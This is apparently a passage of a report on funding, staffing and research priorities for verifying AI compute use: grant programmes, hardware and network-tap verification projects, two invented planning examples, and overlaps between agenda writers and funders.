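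Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which closed in January 2026, also covered technical work and international coordination. In June, Coefficient Giving was still accepting applications to Project Tailwind, which looks for founders to work on AI safety problems that nobody has taken responsibility for.

The Institute for Progress (IFP) pays people to write project plans but does not pay for the research itself. An applicant sends IFP a pitch of 200 to 400 words. If IFP accepts the pitch, the applicant spends 8 to 14 weeks turning it into a project plan and receives $10,000 on publication, along with introductions to funders. IFP's examples include a way for an operator to prove that a cluster runs only models that pass a given evaluation, and methods to find hidden functions in chips. IFP credits an earlier proposal with inspiring a billion-dollar programme at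 the National Science Foundation, but none of the successes it lists is an AI verification project. IFP's *The Launch Sequence* (2025) still showed the call for pitches as open in September 2026.

| Route | Application dates | Money | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, FlexHEG | Until 6 October 2024 | $4.1 million | Closed; nine grants recommended |
| Longview Philanthropy, hardware call | Until 6 June 2025 | $2–10 million planned | Closed; awards unknown |
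| Longview Philanthropy, Frontier AI Fund | Operating since December 2024 | Unknown | Longview chooses the recipients |
| Coefficient Giving, AI governance | Until 25 January 2026 | Typically $200,000–2 million a year per grant | Closed; verification awards unknown |
| Research grants after AViD | Until 8 June 2026 | Unknown | Closed; awards unknown |
| Coefficient Giving, incubator | Until 16 June 2026 | Salary for six months to two years | First cohort closed; members unknown |
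| Coefficient Giving, Project Tailwind | Unknown | Unknown | Open in June 2026 |
| IFP, project plans | Since 23 January 2026 | $10,000 per published plan | Open in September 2026 |

The more recent offers are mostly for related subjects. In October 2026, Nvidia promised British researchers $250 million worth of computing over five years for work on the safety of AI agents, according to The News International's *Nvidia pledges $250 million in compute resources to boost UK AI safety*. In September, Foresight Institute's *Coordination and accountability* invited proposals on verification and proof techniques, mainly for AI agents that monitor one another. The institute's *Request for Proposals* on security, which has quarterly deadlines and a budget of $4.5–5.5 million a year, may suit hardware work better. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists two programmes open to applicants in October, Scaling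 Trust and Safeguarded AI, though it is unclear whether either would fund work on checking compute.

### From a published problem to a result

**Tampering.** By early 2025, TamperSec had built two enclosures of the kind FlexHEG needs, though no results are known from outside attempts to attack them. Researchers at Worcester Polytechnic Institute have since worked on tamper detection and the timed memory test. The Survival and Flourishing Fund listed every grant as general support, so it is impossible to tell which of these results it funded.

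The fund's 12-month target was too ambitious for the whole device. In April 2026, about 16 months after the fund expected to award the grants, Ansari still classed FlexHEG as needing research and development. Amodo's main verification project is now a pilot of network taps and reruns, which work outside the chip. That may well be a better use of the money, since many researchers had moved in the same direction, and general support lets a company change course.

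**Power readings.** In 2025, Longview asked for sensors that could distinguish training from inference, and RAND's overview listed similar problems that July. At AViD, Amir Nuriyev and Gabriel Kulp discussed early work on the subject done at MATS. Gargiulo and Kulp published their power experiment in September 2026, and two months later Kimpson found that two of their classifiers failed on different workloads. This is the clearest case of a listed problem leading to an experiment and then to a test by another researcher, though it is unknown whether Longview funded any of the work.

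**Proofs of training compute.** This problem came up at AViD, and Manifund's *Postdoc work on building affordable zero-knowledge protocols* (2026) describes a small grant to work on it. A researcher who would be based at Sorbonne University asked for about $8,000 a month for 4 to 12 months, and a grantmaker approved the application. The researcher and two collaborators had already produced a preprint. The applicant thinks the most likely failure is that every protocol is either too expensive or open to attack. In that case, the project should still show how cost trades off against security, and might prove some goals impossible. Those findings would be worth the money if they kept a funder from spending millions on a method that could never work.

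Longview Philanthropy's *New funding round on hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs)* offered $2–10 million to start a research organisation that would produce working FlexHEG devices within two to three years. No organisation known to be working on verification in late 2026 fits this description, although one could exist without having been announced. Longview wanted founders with industry experience of secure hardware, who are scarce and can earn a lot elsewhere.

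Demand may also have fallen while the offer was open. Longview cited US export rules that required some data centres to limit how fast model weights could leave. These rules were probably part of the AI Diffusion Framework, which the Commerce Department said in May 2025 that it would withdraw.

### Ways into the field

Milton counts fewer than three verification projects with more than five full-time staff. He estimates that about 15 engineers work on the subject full-time, so one more would increase that number by about 7 per cent. Amodo, Lucid Computing and RAND were all hiring people to build prototypes in May 2026.

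The appeal for help after the Berkeley workshop covered far more than AI research. These are some of the people it asked for, with the work they might do:

- Engineers who program FPGAs could make a tap that hashes traffic at full speed.
- Data centre network engineers could work out where to put taps and account for the traffic they record.
- Specialists in high-frequency trading hardware already know how to copy and timestamp data very quickly.
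- Cryptographers could design commitments and cheaper zero-knowledge proofs.
- Veterans of arms control could write procedures for inspections and disputed alarms.
- People who know China's AI sector could help find Chinese researchers and learn what a Chinese verifier would accept.

The workshop's participants also wanted programme managers, fundraisers and founders, because the field was short of coordination as well as engineers.

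MATS suits people who want to do research under supervision. Projects there have covered power readings, and Lucid has proposed others on attacking confidential computing. CAISH, an AI safety group in Cambridge, England, planned a shorter way to try the work, a week-long hackathon in summer 2026 where participants could pitch to funders and employers. Applications closed on 7 June. The Technical AI Governance Hackathon, a weekend event in Berkeley, took place from 30 January to 1 February.

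Most of the new methods for checking AI have passed tests only on a few chips or with a cooperative operator. Newcomers could therefore be misled if they take literally what the Berkeley organisers told participants, which was that international verification mechanisms "exist and work" and that only practical tools were missing.

Newcomers can do some useful work without a job or grant. For example, someone with access to one suitable chip could start from the published power recordings, look for a way to disguise training from the detectors, and publish the result. Anyone who wants to join a project but has no project idea of their own can sign up to IFP's talent database.

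### An invented example: a network engineer's first project

Suppose a network engineer has six months to spend on verification and wants to build something that other teams will use. The claim to be checked is that everything that left a cluster last month belonged to a declared job. The engineer considers three projects, and the times for the second and third are guesses.

| Project | Weak step | Teams | Time to a first test |
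|---|---|---|---|
| Build a faster tap | The simulated tap handled 39 megabits per second, and a typical connection carries about 2,500 times as much | Amodo, and the researchers who designed the tap | A few months for a small team |
| Measure unexplained traffic | Nobody knows how much traffic a verifier could not match to declared jobs | Amodo's pilot could measure it, but has published no figure | Several weeks on a rented server |
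| Search for hidden clusters | No complete method exists | No public team has a complete system | Probably more than six months |

The search for hidden clusters has the fewest teams, but it would use little of the engineer's skill. The tap needs more than one person, and others have started on it. The engineer therefore chooses to measure unexplained traffic, which could show whether the design is affordable before anyone builds it at scale.

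The tap designers estimate that storing a year's answers would take €22.5 million worth of hard drives, less than 1 per cent of the data centre's cost. If the prover also had to store ten times as much other traffic, the drives for it would cost another €225 million. Storage alone could then use up most of Cankaya's limit for the whole system, which is 10 per cent of the cost of the hardware it monitors.

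The engineer would go about it like this:

1. Rent a server with AI chips and run an openly available model on it.
2. Send it realistic requests for a week and record every packet that enters or leaves.
3. Match the packets to requests, answers, software updates and monitoring.
4. Publish the share that remains unexplained, along with the code.

One server cannot represent a large data centre, so the next step would be to repeat the measurement on Amodo's rack or in Lucid's testbed. Even a discouraging result would show the tap's designers which traffic they have to reduce or regenerate.

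### An invented example: dividing 2 million dollars

Suppose a funder has $2 million to spend over a year, and the claim to be verified is that a rival state has not secretly carried out a large training run anywhere. Suppose, as before, that a verifier would have a 95 per cent chance of catching a false log entry but only a 20 per cent chance of catching a hidden cluster, so a cheating state would build the cluster.

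Improving the check on log entries to 99 per cent would leave the overall chance of detection at 20 per cent, while raising the chance of finding a hidden cluster to 40 per cent would double it. Hidden clusters are also the problem with the fewest public teams. But progress there may be slow, and intelligence agencies may have better data than any grant recipient. The funder therefore makes that the largest grant, but arranges an early test:

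- **$700,000 to search for hidden clusters.** A referee selects real data centres and keeps their locations secret. The team has six months to find them from satellite images, sales records and electricity data, and the referee counts the sites it finds and its false leads.
- **$600,000 for attacks on power monitors, taps and enclosures.** The attackers may change their methods after each failure, and everyone agrees in advance to publish the results.
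- **$400,000 to count false alarms on a working cluster.** *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* calls for such tests before anyone deploys a system. The evidence so far is thin, since Kimpson's rate rests on a single alarm.
- **$100,000 for theory.** This would cover a year of a project like the one on Manifund.
- **$200,000 in reserve.** The funder decides how to spend it after the six-month test.

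New methods of rerunning a model's answers get nothing, because that work already has the most teams and some commercial customers.

The funder cannot pay for the years of serious effort that Harack and colleagues think data centre verification needs, but can learn where a larger budget should go. If the search team finds only sites that were already in public databases, the funder could spend the reserve on monitors for known clusters. A funder who wanted to improve audits of companies would divide the money differently from the start, since a company is unlikely to hide a large data centre.

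This budget of roughly £1.5 million equals 10 to 30 per cent of Milton's estimate of all spending so far. The funder should therefore ask other donors what they plan to support, or they may all pay for the same experiment.

### When the same people write the agendas and fund the work

Aidan O'Gara, Longview Philanthropy's AI programme officer, is the lead author of the paper from the August 2024 workshop on hardware mechanisms. Longview's 2025 call cites that paper and gives four example mechanisms that closely match the paper's four. The Future of Life Institute helped fund the FlexHEG grants, and FlexHEG's lead author, James Petrie, later represented the institute at the Berkeley workshop.

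Abbey Chaver, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, drew up a shortlist of neglected problems in AI security that included secure compute verification. Chaver described the investigation behind it as relatively shallow and said the shortlist was not the organisation's official position. The incubator then recruited people to work on the shortlisted problems. The *Workshop on Assurance and Verification of AI Development (AViD)* also lists Chaver as a speaker.

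Funders and think tanks overlap too. Coefficient Giving's *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026) announced that a co-founder of IFP had joined Coefficient, an early supporter of IFP. ARIA's chair, Matt Clifford, and its chief executive advise IFP on its call for projects. Clifford also co-founded Entrepreneurs First, one of TamperSec's supporters. IFP published *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, in which Nora Ammann and Dalrymple make the case for checks in hardware. Milton names Ammann as the head of an ARIA programme that might share the cost of verification grants with the UK AI Security Institute. His own company, Amodo, could benefit from those grants.

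None of this shows that anyone acted improperly. In a field this small, the people who understand the problems best will often write the agendas, and a funder who lacks their expertise might pay for a method that specialists already know is broken. Longview could also offer to introduce applicants to the developers of an existing location prototype. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave unusual ideas some chance of funding by favouring projects that excited at least one of its four recommenders, even if the others were unconvinced.

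Agendas that share authors and assumptions can be mistaken for independent agreement. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, Longview and IFP all gave examples of verification projects, but none of the examples is a method for finding hidden clusters. A newcomer who read all three calls might conclude that this problem was unimportant or already solved. The agendas are therefore more useful for choosing an experiment on a known cluster than for deciding how to divide money across the whole field.

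Independent tests, such as those planned for Lucid's European testbed, can correct some of these errors. Academics did something similar when they published an attack that broke the original proof-of-learning scheme. Kimpson's test of the power classifiers was less independent, because Kimpson has written papers with Mauricio Baker of RAND, where Kulp also works. Kimpson still reported the negative result.

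No team with a state's skill at attacking hardware has yet publicly tested the field's verification equipment. The review that Milton proposes for the UK AI Security Institute could provide such a test. An attempt by a Chinese team to defeat the same equipment would be at least as valuable, because the team would be less likely to share the designers' assumptions.
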